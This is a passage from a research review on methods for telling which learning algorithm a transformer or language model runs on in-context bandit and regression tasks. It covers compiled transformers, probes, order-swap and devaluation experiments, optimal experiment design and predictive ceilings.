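A probe can't always separate a belief from the prediction it supports. In one of the four families of processes, the belief and the prediction can be calculated from each other by a linear formula, so a linear probe that finds one will also find the other. The other three families don't have this problem, and in them the probes recovered more about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities could explain. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models encode their predictions on structured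 surfaces in their activity, and that interventions need to account for the shape of these surfaces. Its results so far cover only numerical tasks.

Showing that a model uses a belief state does not establish how the model computes it. One model could update the belief state after each token, while another could sum over the whole sequence and then correct the result, and both could have the same belief state at the same point. Distinguishing them requires tracing how the model builds the belief state, as Piotrowski and colleagues did in small transformers.

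## Tests on transformers whose algorithm is known in advance

We can test model fitting on transformers whose algorithms we know in advance, rather than on networks whose algorithms researchers had to work out after training. We record a transformer's choices, fit the usual candidate models to them, and check whether the best-fitting one matches the true algorithm. Repeating this with many networks gives a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true algorithm and a column for each winning model. We should also run the test with the true algorithm left out of the candidate set, because researchers studying a real language model can't be sure they have included it.

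Akam and colleagues tested their fits on simulated agents in a similar way, but those agents were ordinary programs, not transformers. To build a transformer that runs a known algorithm, researchers can write its weights by hand. They can also train it to imitate histories produced by an algorithm or to predict the best action, but training doesn't guarantee that it follows the algorithm's steps.

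### Writing the algorithm into the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change each token separately. Others select certain tokens and average a quantity over them, and the compiler turns these into attention steps. The compiler also gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, so anyone can look up where it is stored.

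One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks. If it marked wins instead and averaged only over the payouts, it would be a slot-machine player that rereads the record and takes a plain average. After three wins and a loss, in any order, its estimate would be 0.75.

Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, which tend to pack many variables into shared space. The programs also take a lot of work to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs along with their compiled weights. GPT-4-turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, but current models would probably need less help.

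Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, wrote weights for temporal-difference learning, which extends the delta rule to rewards that arrive later. Its prediction error is

r + γV(next) − V(current)

where V(next) is the value of the situation that follows and γ sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0, this is the prediction error of the delta rule.

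Each layer of their network makes one update using the whole prompt instead of a single round. The layer computes a prediction error for every event using the same current estimate, averages the errors and applies the correction. For example, if one machine pays 1, 0, 1 and 1, the starting value is 0, γ = 0 and the learning rate is 0.3, each layer moves the value 30 percent of the way toward the average payout of 0.75. The values after the first three layers are 0.225, 0.383 and 0.493.

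The order of the payouts doesn't affect this result. The ordinary delta rule with the same learning rate would end at 0.613, or at 0.460 if the loss came last. So a researcher who fitted this network's outputs would find that a scaled-down average describes them perfectly and that the delta rule doesn't. The researcher could then miss the prediction errors that the network computes with a learning rate of 0.3.

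Wang, Blaser and colleagues also trained transformers to estimate values on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, without specifying a method. The trained weights closely matched the handwritten ones after rescaling. The same architecture could have run a rival method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it. This is much better evidence than a match between outputs, although most of it comes from small networks with simplified attention. The networks also only estimate values, so a test of choice models would need a choice rule.

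### Imitating an algorithm's histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded each run, including the early mistakes. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the record up to that point. The trained transformer could learn new tasks in context.

In the slot-machine test, the source algorithm was upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the machine with the highest estimated payout plus a bonus for machines it has rarely tried. The good machines were usually odd-numbered during training and even-numbered during the test, yet the transformer did nearly as well as UCB.

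Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as a function from long histories to action probabilities, which belongs to Marr's computational level. A transformer can copy that function without copying UCB's steps, so matching UCB's behavior doesn't mean that it runs UCB.

In Laskin and colleagues' other experiments, the transformer must have followed different steps from the algorithm it was trained to imitate. The source algorithms learned by changing the weights of their own neural networks, while the transformer's weights stayed fixed and it worked from a limited stretch of recent history. The transformer also learned faster than its source. In one test, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the source's record, which trained the transformer to improve in bigger jumps. We therefore shouldn't expect a learning rate fitted to the transformer's choices to match the source's.

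### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best slot machine from a record of plays. The training program generates the machines, so it can label the best one, and the transformer has no learning algorithm to imitate. When the trained transformer chose machines by sampling from its output probabilities, it explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling.

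Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a Bayesian method. Before each pick, it draws one possible set of winning chances from its current probability distribution and picks the machine that would be best if they were true. Suppose every winning chance is equally likely at first, the left machine has won its only play, and the right machine is untried. The probability that left is better is then 2/3, so Thompson sampling picks left with probability 2/3. The trained network also gives left a probability of 2/3, because left is the better machine in two thirds of the training examples with this record. The network picks each machine with the same probability as Thompson sampling, but it can do so without drawing any winning chances.

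Lee and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same distribution of action sequences if the network has learned its training distribution exactly. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm that gathered the training records does not affect the function the network learns. In one experiment, the machines' payouts were related, but the Thompson sampling algorithm that gathered the records did not use this relationship. The network learned to use it and did much better than Thompson sampling.

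*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) treats decision pretraining as a special case of imitating an expert algorithm. Whichever form the training takes, researchers have to examine the network's internals to find the steps it carries out. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) does this for a transformer whose strategy fits neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning.

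### Is in-context regression gradient descent?

Researchers have disagreed about the steps even for a much simpler task. The prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule y = w·x, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly changes w in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. After one step its prediction is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

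where η is the step size and N the number of pairs. This is a sum of the listed outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, and simplified attention can compute it directly. "One step of gradient descent" and "a lookup weighted by similarity" are therefore two names for the same calculation.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), a trained one-layer network made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. The researchers noted that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", so they also compared the network's weights with weights written by hand to perform that step. The two sets matched after rescaling, and a network using their average worked equally well. This is strong evidence, but only for a one-layer network.

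A five-layer network did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched the network almost perfectly with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step, but they had to tune ten extra parameters, and averaging the weights no longer worked. The evidence that this network runs GD++ is therefore mainly that GD++ fits its behavior well.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues compared transformers of different depths with several textbook methods. One step of gradient descent came closest to the one-layer transformer, though not very close. Ridge regression, which favors small weights, best matched transformers with two to four layers, and ordinary least squares matched those with eight or more.

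But many procedures reach the least-squares solution. Gradient descent from zero gets there if it runs long enough, and so does a method that corrects the solution one pair at a time. Akyürek and colleagues place these comparisons at Marr's computational level and use probes to look for the algorithm's steps. The probes recovered the sum of y_i x_i around layer 7 and the estimate of w around layer 12. This order makes sense for a regression algorithm, but the researchers expected variants of both gradient descent and ridge regression to compute these quantities, so we can't tell from the probes which one the network uses.

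The speed of progress from layer to layer is more informative. Newton's method uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. On this problem, each Newton step squares the remaining error, while a gradient descent step might halve it. Starting from an error of 0.5, Newton's method would then reach 0.004 in three steps and gradient descent in seven. Matching the fourth Newton step would take eight more gradient descent steps. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found that predictions from successive layers followed Newton's method, at about three iterations per middle layer, and that gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to keep up.

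These findings are compatible, because the networks differed in depth and in their type of attention. For the deeper networks, Newton's method now has better support than plain gradient descent, although another method that converges equally fast might match the layers too. Proofs that a transformer could run a method don't show which method it does run, since such proofs exist for several rivals. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends these proofs to Newton-type methods for logistic regression.

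### The closest existing test

No published study seems to have fitted cognitive models to transformers with known algorithms and reported a confusion matrix. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, come closest. They trained small transformers to imitate UCB, Q-learning (a relative of the delta rule for sequences of actions) and a Bayesian planner that decides whether to accept a penalty for another clue or answer. Each network's action probabilities came within 0.02 of those of the algorithm it imitated, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

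Linear probes also recovered the sources' internal quantities, such as UCB's counts, with little error. Wu and colleagues then applied the source's update rule to the quantities decoded before an event and found that the result closely matched those decoded afterward. But a probe that is accurate both before and after the event must produce this match even if the network recomputes everything from the prompt, so the check can't show that the network carries out the update.

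Longer records were more informative. When Wu and colleagues doubled the record length, the error grew by 0.051 for Q-learning but only 0.010 for UCB. Attention can add up UCB's counts in parallel at any record length, while each Q-learning update depends on the ones before it. The researchers had expected this difference, but they caution that it does not show what the networks learned to do.

The study also contains something close to one row of a confusion matrix. Wu and colleagues compared the network trained on the Bayesian planner with five candidate policies, using histories on which the candidates disagree. The network was closest to the Bayesian planner, at a distance of 0.018, followed by a planner that looks only two steps ahead, at 0.075. A planner that looks one step ahead was at 0.214. If the Bayesian planner had been left out, the two-step planner would have been closest by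 a wide margin, and 0.075 would have looked like a good match.

These candidates had no parameters fitted to the network's choices. Cognitive models do, and fitting could make a wrong model look closer still.

### A test built around the casino task

A fuller test could use the casino task of Schubert and colleagues, so that its error rates would bear directly on their result for Claude. Researchers would write the weights of five transformers:

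| Network | What it computes before each pick | Model that should win |
|---|---|---|
| Updater | Delta-rule updates in order, one after another through the layers | Delta rule |
| Rereader | A sum of past payouts, each discounted by the number of later plays on that machine | Delta rule |
| Counter | Each machine's wins and plays, and then the Bayesian estimate | Bayesian counter |
| Repeater | A tally of its own recent picks, ignoring payouts | Repetition rule |
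| Copier | The last pick in this casino and whether it paid | Repeat after a win, switch after a loss |

The updater needs roughly one layer per round, but researchers who write the weights can make the network as deep as they like. Wu and colleagues prove that a transformer of this kind can closely approximate a broad class of step-by-step learners. The updater and the rereader have the same choice probabilities, so the delta rule counts as the right answer for both. Researchers can also use the pair to test methods for examining a network's internals, since those methods should distinguish the two.

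Each network would play as Claude did, making 96 choices in each of 50 runs. Researchers would repeat this experiment about 250 times per network, enough to measure a success rate of 80 percent to within about five percentage points. They would also use these runs to check whether the fitted learning rates match those written into the weights.

The researchers would then fit the choices with two candidate sets. The full set contains every model in the table plus the two-rate delta rule, while the other contains only the one-rate and two-rate delta rules that Schubert and colleagues compared. The smaller set therefore lacks the true model for the counter, the repeater and the copier. For these networks, the researchers should mainly check how often the two-rate rule wins with a posterior probability of at least 0.94, and whether its rates resemble Claude's 0.86 and 0.08. If the repeater often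 produced this pattern, Claude's rates would be weak evidence that it learns from prediction errors. The researchers should also simulate choices from each winning model to see whether this would have revealed that the wrong model had won.

Even if the delta rule usually wins the model comparison for updaters, a win is weak evidence that a network is an updater if the rule also wins often for repeaters. Suppose it wins 90 percent of the time for updaters and 60 percent of the time for repeaters. If the two kinds of network are equally common, a network for which the delta rule wins has only a 60 percent chance of being an updater. Nobody knows how common each kind is among language models.

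Real language models are also messier than these five networks. They may favor the first machine listed or combine several strategies, so researchers should write some networks that do the same. If the wrong model often fit best even for the five simpler networks, we would have little reason to trust the fits for Claude.

Finally, researchers could train ordinary transformers to copy each written network from its histories, using perhaps 20 random starting points, and repeat the analysis. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), noisy histories can make it ambiguous what a network should learn. Before fitting any behavioral models, the researchers should therefore compare each copy's choice probabilities with the original's on new histories, because they might otherwise blame the fitting method for errors caused by a bad copy.

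## Behavioral experiments that separate rival algorithms

Rival algorithms may predict the same choices after most of the histories that ordinary play produces. Researchers can therefore learn more from fewer choices by finding the histories where the predictions differ and testing the language model on those.

### The same outcomes in a different order

Suppose a slot machine has paid on two of its four plays. A Bayesian counter with a uniform prior puts its chance of paying at (1 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 0.5, whatever the order. A delta rule with α = 0.3 and a starting value of 0.5 gives recent payouts more weight:

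1, 1, 0, 0: 0.5 → 0.65 → 0.755 → 0.529 → 0.370

0, 0, 1, 1: 0.5 → 0.35 → 0.245 → 0.472 → 0.630

Now let the player choose between this machine and one that, according to the prompt, pays exactly half the time. With β = 5, different players would pick the first machine with these probabilities:

| Player | After 1, 1, 0, 0 | After 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian counter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delta rule | 0.34 | 0.66 |
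| Repeats its recent picks, ignoring payouts | above 0.50 | the same |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | 0 | 1 |

If the player uses the delta rule, each choice favors that rule over the counter by about 0.05 in log-likelihood on average. A Bayes factor of 10 therefore takes about 46 choices, or 23 after each history. The counter would fit better about one time in eight with 46 choices, and about one time in a hundred with 200.

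Longer histories work better. After n wins and n losses in two blocks, the delta rule's values for the two orders differ by

[1 − (1 − α)^n]²

With α = 0.3, the difference is 0.26 for blocks of two and 0.94 for blocks of ten. With blocks of ten, about six choices are enough for a Bayes factor of 10. With α = 0.1, the difference for blocks of two is only 0.04, so a null result would provide little evidence.

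Researchers can run this test without knowing β, because the counter is indifferent at every β, while the delta rule always favors the machine more when its wins came last. But they need more than two histories, because a player that repeats after a win and switches after a loss, following this rule only 66 percent of the time, matches the delta rule in both columns. The history 1, 1, 1, 0 distinguishes them. The delta rule still values the machine at 0.58 and picks it with probability 0.60, while the other player picks it with probability 0.34. No history separates the delta rule from recency-weighted rereading, which always makes the same choices.

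### Rerunning and editing the record

Because a language model carries nothing over between prompts, researchers can also edit a history between runs. They can swap two payouts and leave everything else unchanged, or add picks the model never made. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt usually returns the same pick, so estimating a probability from picks requires sampling at temperature 1. If researchers can read token probabilities instead, they don't need those repeated runs and can use them to test different wordings and machine names.

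Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read probabilities this way from eight open models. They gave each model a list of 100 coin flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time and the last 50 from one that does so 25 percent of the time. By the end, an exact counter should predict heads with a probability near 0.5, and a counter that forgets old flips should be near 0.25. A counter that multiplies its old counts by γ before adding each new flip described the models, almost perfectly in some cases, while exact counting did not. The best-fitting γ was between 0.31 and 0.91, depending on the model.

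Gupta and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating over a short time horizon. But such a counter is a delta rule with α = 1 − γ once its total count has settled, so the same curves also support learning rates between 0.09 and 0.69. The experiment is good evidence against exact counting, but it doesn't show whether the model is forgetting old counts or correcting a value. It also didn't include a candidate algorithm that infers that someone has switched the coin.

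The method requires token probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues could not get from GPT-4 or Claude. The alternative is to sample the model's choices, which requires many more calls.

### Tests of Bayesian consistency

Comparing a model with one particular counter would be unfair if the model is Bayesian but has an unusual prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that holds for any prior, as long as the order of the data carries no information. If a Bayesian predictor samples further data from its own predictions, its prediction must stay the same on average.

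After two heads and a tail, a counter with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.60. Simulating one more toss from this prediction gives heads with probability 0.60, which raises the prediction to 0.667, or tails with probability 0.40, which lowers it to 0.50. The average prediction is unchanged, at 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A model without it changes its predictions when it has received no new evidence.

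Falck and colleagues gave language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a list of 50 coin flips and had them continue it. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 flips, more models drifted outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over short continuations. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

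Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than failures over short ones because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, accidental departures from Bayesian prediction accumulate. A model that departs by accident on 1 percent of steps will do so at least once in 63 percent of 100-step continuations. The data were also simple and artificial.

The martingale test cannot separate a counter from a delta rule, because a delta rule also passes it despite being sensitive to order. When outcomes are sampled from the delta rule's own estimate V, their average is V, so the average next estimate is V + α(V − V) = V. Falck and colleagues also measured how much the sampled continuations vary, which is more useful here. This variation should keep shrinking as a Bayesian predictor receives more flips, but not for a delta rule with a constant rate. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while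 Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that reordering a history changes the predictions and that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction. They ask how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 coin flips, two Qwen2.5 models had a logarithmic loss, the penalty used in training, only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian predictor's.

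That result shows that the models predict well, but a small loss is weak evidence of which algorithm they run. On a coin with a fixed bias, a delta rule with a learning rate of about 0.05 would also lose roughly 0.02 bits per flip. The choice of histories matters too, as Chlon and colleagues' comparison with a predictor that uses the raw frequency of heads shows. After four flips, the smaller model was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the raw-frequency one. After 256 flips, the difference had vanished because the two predictors are nearly the same by then.

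For that comparison, they averaged each prediction over many orders of the same flips. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also shuffles the examples to make predictions less dependent on order. This may help produce good predictions, but it removes the differences between orders that could distinguish a counter from a delta rule.

Chlon and colleagues also traced the order effects to the information a transformer receives about each token's position. When they restarted the position labels within each example, the predictions varied about 21 times less between orders. Small transformers they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every order, so those networks cannot have used a delta rule.

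### Making a reward worthless

Outcome devaluation is an older animal-research test designed to separate habits from choices that depend on an action's expected outcome. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then pairs the pellets with illness, away from the lever, and later lets the rat press without delivering any pellets. If the rat presses because it expects pellets, it should press less. If a stored value or habit drives the pressing, the rat should keep pressing, because it has experienced nothing at the lever that would change that value.

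Suppose an experimenter changes the slot machine task so that the left machine pays in red tokens and the right one in blue. A delta-rule player that values left at 0.733 and right at 0.5 picks left with probability 0.76 when β = 5. The experimenter then adds to the prompt that red tokens are now worthless and asks for one more pick. The delta-rule player's stored value hasn't changed, so it still picks left with probability 0.76. A player that works out what the left machine is now worth values it at zero and picks it with probability 0.08, so two or three picks are enough to tell the two players apart.

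A switch to the right machine wouldn't prove planning, though. A player would also switch if it reread the payouts and counted only blue tokens, or if it just avoided any machine the record links to the word "red".

Continuing to pick left also has more than one explanation. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss an experiment in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. The patients' habits might have been too strong, or they might not have learned well which response earned which outcome, and they did know less about this. To test both explanations in language-model agents, Schulz and Scheuber propose training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, devaluing the outcome, and asking each copy which response earns which outcome.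 If excess habit is the cause, only the long-trained copy should persist, and it should still answer the questions correctly. If weak knowledge is the cause, both copies should persist and do badly on the questions.

Even so, they expect the behavior to narrow down the explanation only a little, because there can be many ways to solve a simple task. They would rely mainly on silencing a link from cue to response in the network, if researchers can find one.

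### Testing for inference and planning

Another design separates subjects that accumulate value from subjects that infer a hidden state. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, mice moved between two water ports, only one of which could give a reward at a time. A single reward therefore proved that a mouse was at the right port, and its earlier rewards there added no information. A mouse that infers which port is active should tolerate the same number of consecutive failures before leaving, however many rewards came first, while a mouse that accumulates value should stay longer after more rewards. Early in training, the 18 mice tolerated more failures after more rewards, but this effect was much weaker by the last three of the 12 days.

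State inference can in turn look like planning, as it did in the two-step task, where the latent-state agent could rely on routes that never changed. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) made the routes change in a version for mice. A mouse chose a top or bottom port, which usually led to a water port on the left or right. The usual routes occasionally swapped, independently of which side gave water more often. A fixed rule such as "if left is better, choose top" is therefore wrong about half the time in the long run, whereas a planner can track the routes and adjust.

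The 17 mice made about 230,000 choices. The standard analysis would have found no sign of planning, because the interaction between reward and transition on the previous trial had no detectable effect. Simulations showed that this analysis no longer applied. A planner that is still learning the routes takes a common transition as evidence that the chosen port leads to its intended destination, so it tends to repeat the choice. The mice also tended to repeat choices after common transitions, while a simulated model-free agent hardly did. The best-fitting model included planning, model-free learning, forgetting and several kinds of repetition.

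Researchers could test a language model by giving the ships neutral names and swapping their routes partway through the record. Announcing the swap would be quicker, but then the model could pass the test by exchanging two names in a rule it already used.

### Simulating the fitted model

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue that researchers should try to falsify models as well as compare them, and should reject even the best-scoring model if simulations of the fitted model can't produce the behavior in question. The repetition rule fails this test because it could not switch after the good option turned bad.

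The same approach could test the two-rate rule that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude's choices. With their average rates (0.86 and 0.08), a machine whose value starts at 0.5 still has a value of 0.61 after paying once and then failing five times. Claude should therefore prefer it to a machine that pays half the time, whatever the value of β. A Bayesian counter would value the same machine at 0.25 and avoid it. If Claude avoided it, the rule with these rates would be wrong, however well it fit the casino choices. If Claude picked it, the rule would have passed a serious test, but a player that ignores losses or repeats its own picks would pass too.

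### Picking the most informative trials

The simplest way to find an experiment that separates rival models is to simulate the models before collecting data. When Wilson and Collins simulated their five models of a slot-machine task, the models differed widely in how often they stayed after a win and switched after a loss. The differences between more complicated models are hard to guess, but researchers can have a computer search for them.

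Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, explain how. For each possible design d, they simulate choices y from every candidate model m and estimate the expected information gain:

U(d) = E[log p(m | y, d) − log p(m)]

An experiment's expected information gain is how much it should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the counter and the delta rule start out equally likely, so identifying the right one would take 1 bit. After four wins in a row, observing one choice should provide only about 0.001 bits, because both models predict that the player will probably choose the machine. After two wins followed by two losses, it should provide 0.018 bits, and after ten wins followed by ten losses, 0.16 bits.

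Valentin and colleagues used the method to design games with three slot machines. Earlier studies had mostly given machines moderate chances of paying. The method instead produced one game in which the machines paid 0, 0 and 60 percent of the time, and another in which two machines always paid and the third never did. In the second game, a player gains nothing by switching between the two machines that always pay, so any switching or sticking reveals a tendency unrelated to reward.

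They then tested 326 people, some with these games and some with conventional ones. The new games gave more certainty about which model best described each person, but they also changed how often each model came out best. A model in which players tend to repeat or avoid their last choice was best for 14 percent of people in the conventional games and 45 percent in the new ones. The share best described by a model with hidden exploring and exploiting states fell from 51 to 18 percent.

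Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may adapt their strategy to the game, which none of their candidate models allowed for. The search is optimal only for separating the models it is given, so it can lead researchers to an unusual game that separates three models efficiently even when all three are wrong.

### When the test changes the strategy

Mice may adapt in the same way. Akam and colleagues ran one version of their two-step task with fixed routes and another with changing routes, and the mice behaved so differently that the researchers think they used different strategies in the two versions. The version that can detect planning may therefore also make mice more likely to plan.

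Small changes in format can have a similar effect on language models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same coin flips, either all in one prompt or one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' predictions followed visibly different paths in the two formats. The difference shrank in larger models, but their predictions were often too close to 0 or 1. Researchers therefore need to repeat a result in other formats before treating it as a fact about the model. To find out how a model plays a particular game, they can take records from that game and reorder only a few payouts, which keeps the test as close as possible to ordinary play.

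A model may fail a test because the test is too hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by measuring an agent's basic abilities before changing the layout of a grid world in ways that don't make it more difficult. A model may also pass because its training text describes how such experiments turn out. Schulz and Scheuber suggest showing the materials to language models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. If they can, the original model's result may reflect what people have written about the experiment. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, and none of those that used a machine trained on text had ruled out this explanation.

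Sometimes even a well-designed experiment with a lot of data cannot separate two algorithms. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports data from about 181,000 trials with 18 mice in a two-step task with fixed routes. Simulations ruled out the standard planner and the standard latent-state model, because both respond equally to rewards and failures, while the mice responded mainly to rewards. The researchers then modified each model to respond unequally, and both versions reproduced the choices closely. They could not distinguish the two by comparing likelihoods or by using a model that mixed them.

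The choices didn't reveal whether a reward at one water port lowers the value of the other port, as it does in the latent-state model but not in the planner. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues measured the activity of dopamine neurons, which responds to changes in expected reward. After a reward at one port, the response was weaker when the mouse next reached the other port, as the latent-state model predicts.

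## Predictive ceilings and flexible models as yardsticks

The best model in a comparison may still predict a player's choices badly. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* gives an example from people playing the two-step task. The hybrid model, which mixes planning with model-free learning, had an average BIC of 255.2, against 257.9 for a purely model-free learner (lower is better). The study also had a language model write and revise hundreds of candidate programs. When the search started from either of these standard models, the selected programs averaged about 221 on people whose choices the search had not used. The hybrid was less than 3 points better than the model-free learner, but it missed patterns that would have improved its score by at least 34.

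To judge the best-fitting model, we need to know how well any model could have predicted the choices. This best possible score, the predictive ceiling, is usually below perfect prediction because choices are partly random.

### Computing the ceiling for a language model

Suppose a language model's token probabilities show that, after a certain history, it picks machine A with probability 0.8. If a fitted model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty (again −ln p for each pick) is

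S(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.500 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No model, including an exact copy of the network, can do better on average.

| Fitted model's probability for A | Penalty in nats per choice | Share of what can be predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.526 | 87% |
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 53% |
| 0.55 | 0.638 | 29% |
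| 0.50 (chance) | 0.693 | 0% |

The last column gives each model's improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. For the model that predicts 0.70, this is (0.693 − 0.526)/(0.693 − 0.500), or 87 percent.

Over 1,000 such choices, the model that gives A a probability of 0.60 would beat the one that gives it 0.55 by about 46 in log-likelihood. This is a Bayes factor of around 10²⁰, yet the better model captures only about half of what can be predicted. Counting correct predictions wouldn't reveal this shortfall either, because every model in the table that favors A predicts correctly 80 percent of the time.

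In a real game the probability changes with the history, so researchers would compute the best score after each history and average the results. They would also have to account for the probability a language model gives to tokens that aren't legal answers. If the model gives A 0.72, B 0.18 and everything else 0.10, its probability of picking A among the legal answers is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* scores language models over the whole vocabulary but cognitive models only over the legal answers. In this example, that would add 0.105 nats to the language model's penalty, however it splits the remaining 0.90 between the two machines.

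The ceiling also depends on the temperature. Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both used temperature zero, at which a perfect model could predict almost every choice, so the best possible penalty is close to zero. In the earlier hypothetical fit to Claude, the two-rate rule reached a log-likelihood of −55 on 96 choices, a penalty of 0.573 nats per choice. At temperature zero, it would capture only 17 percent of what can be predicted, even though its posterior probability was 0.94.

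When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final token depends on that reasoning, so researchers would have to run each history many times and count how often the model makes each choice.

### What the remaining gap reveals

The model that says 0.70 instead of 0.80 falls 0.026 nats short of the ceiling. After any one history, the gap is

Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the possible picks, p is the language model's probability for each and q is the fitted model's. Since the ceiling already accounts for randomness, a gap that persists over many choices means that the fitted model is wrong somewhere.

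Researchers can find where a fitted model goes wrong by looking at each history separately. A model that is exactly right after 19 histories out of 20, but predicts a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.8 after the twentieth, has an average gap of 0.027 nats. This is nearly the same as the gap for the model that is slightly wrong every time. If the large errors all occur when the player returns to a machine after a long absence, for example, a Kalman filter would be an obvious candidate to try next.

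A model that beats the ceiling by more than chance can explain must be using information that was not available before the choice. Automated searches can produce such programs, so *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models* alters later outcomes in the record and rejects any program whose predictions for earlier choices change.

Reaching the predictive ceiling doesn't identify the algorithm a language model runs. If the delta rule reaches the ceiling, so does recency-weighted rereading, and so would a table listing the right probability for each tested history. To choose between behavioral models that reach the ceiling, researchers need to test new histories or take measurements inside the network.

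### Estimating the ceiling for people

Researchers cannot return a person to an earlier state of mind and ask for the same choice again, so they train a flexible network on people's choices and use its score to estimate the predictive ceiling.

Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, tested this on simulated players of the two-step task. They created 100 players from each of three models, including the hybrid and a habit model, and varied how randomly the players chose. For each group, a recurrent network predicted the choices better than every model except the one that had generated them.

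They then imagined three laboratories that each knew only one of the models. Each laboratory would suspect its model was wrong for a player if the network predicted that player better than the model did. This method classified 86 percent of players correctly, compared with 70 percent when a logistic regression replaced the network.

Ger and colleagues applied the method to 54 people to find out why the hybrid model predicted people with lower IQs less well. The hybrid might have described their strategy badly, or they might have chosen more randomly. The network's advantage over the hybrid suggested that the hybrid described strategies badly about as often for people with lower IQs as for the others. The researchers also had to stop training the network earlier on data from people with lower IQs, which suggested more randomness because a network starts to learn accidents in the data sooner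 when the data are noisy. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that the hybrid predicted these people less well mostly because they chose more randomly.

A network's score is only a lower bound on how predictable choices are. In the simulations, the true model always did better than the network, but with real people nobody has the true model. If a theory and a network get the same score, they could both be missing the same pattern.

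Networks are also hard to interpret. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using networks with very few units, which makes it feasible to follow how each unit changes after a win or a loss. But those units belong to the fitted network, and they are no more certain to exist in the person than the delta rule's stored value.

### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for behavioral models of people and language models at the same time. Both played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, or bots, scoring 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven bots followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, and eight were designed to detect and exploit patterns in the player's moves.

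The human data came from an earlier study of 411 people, who made about 129,000 choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B each made 90,000. Every model except GPT OSS 120B won more often than people did.

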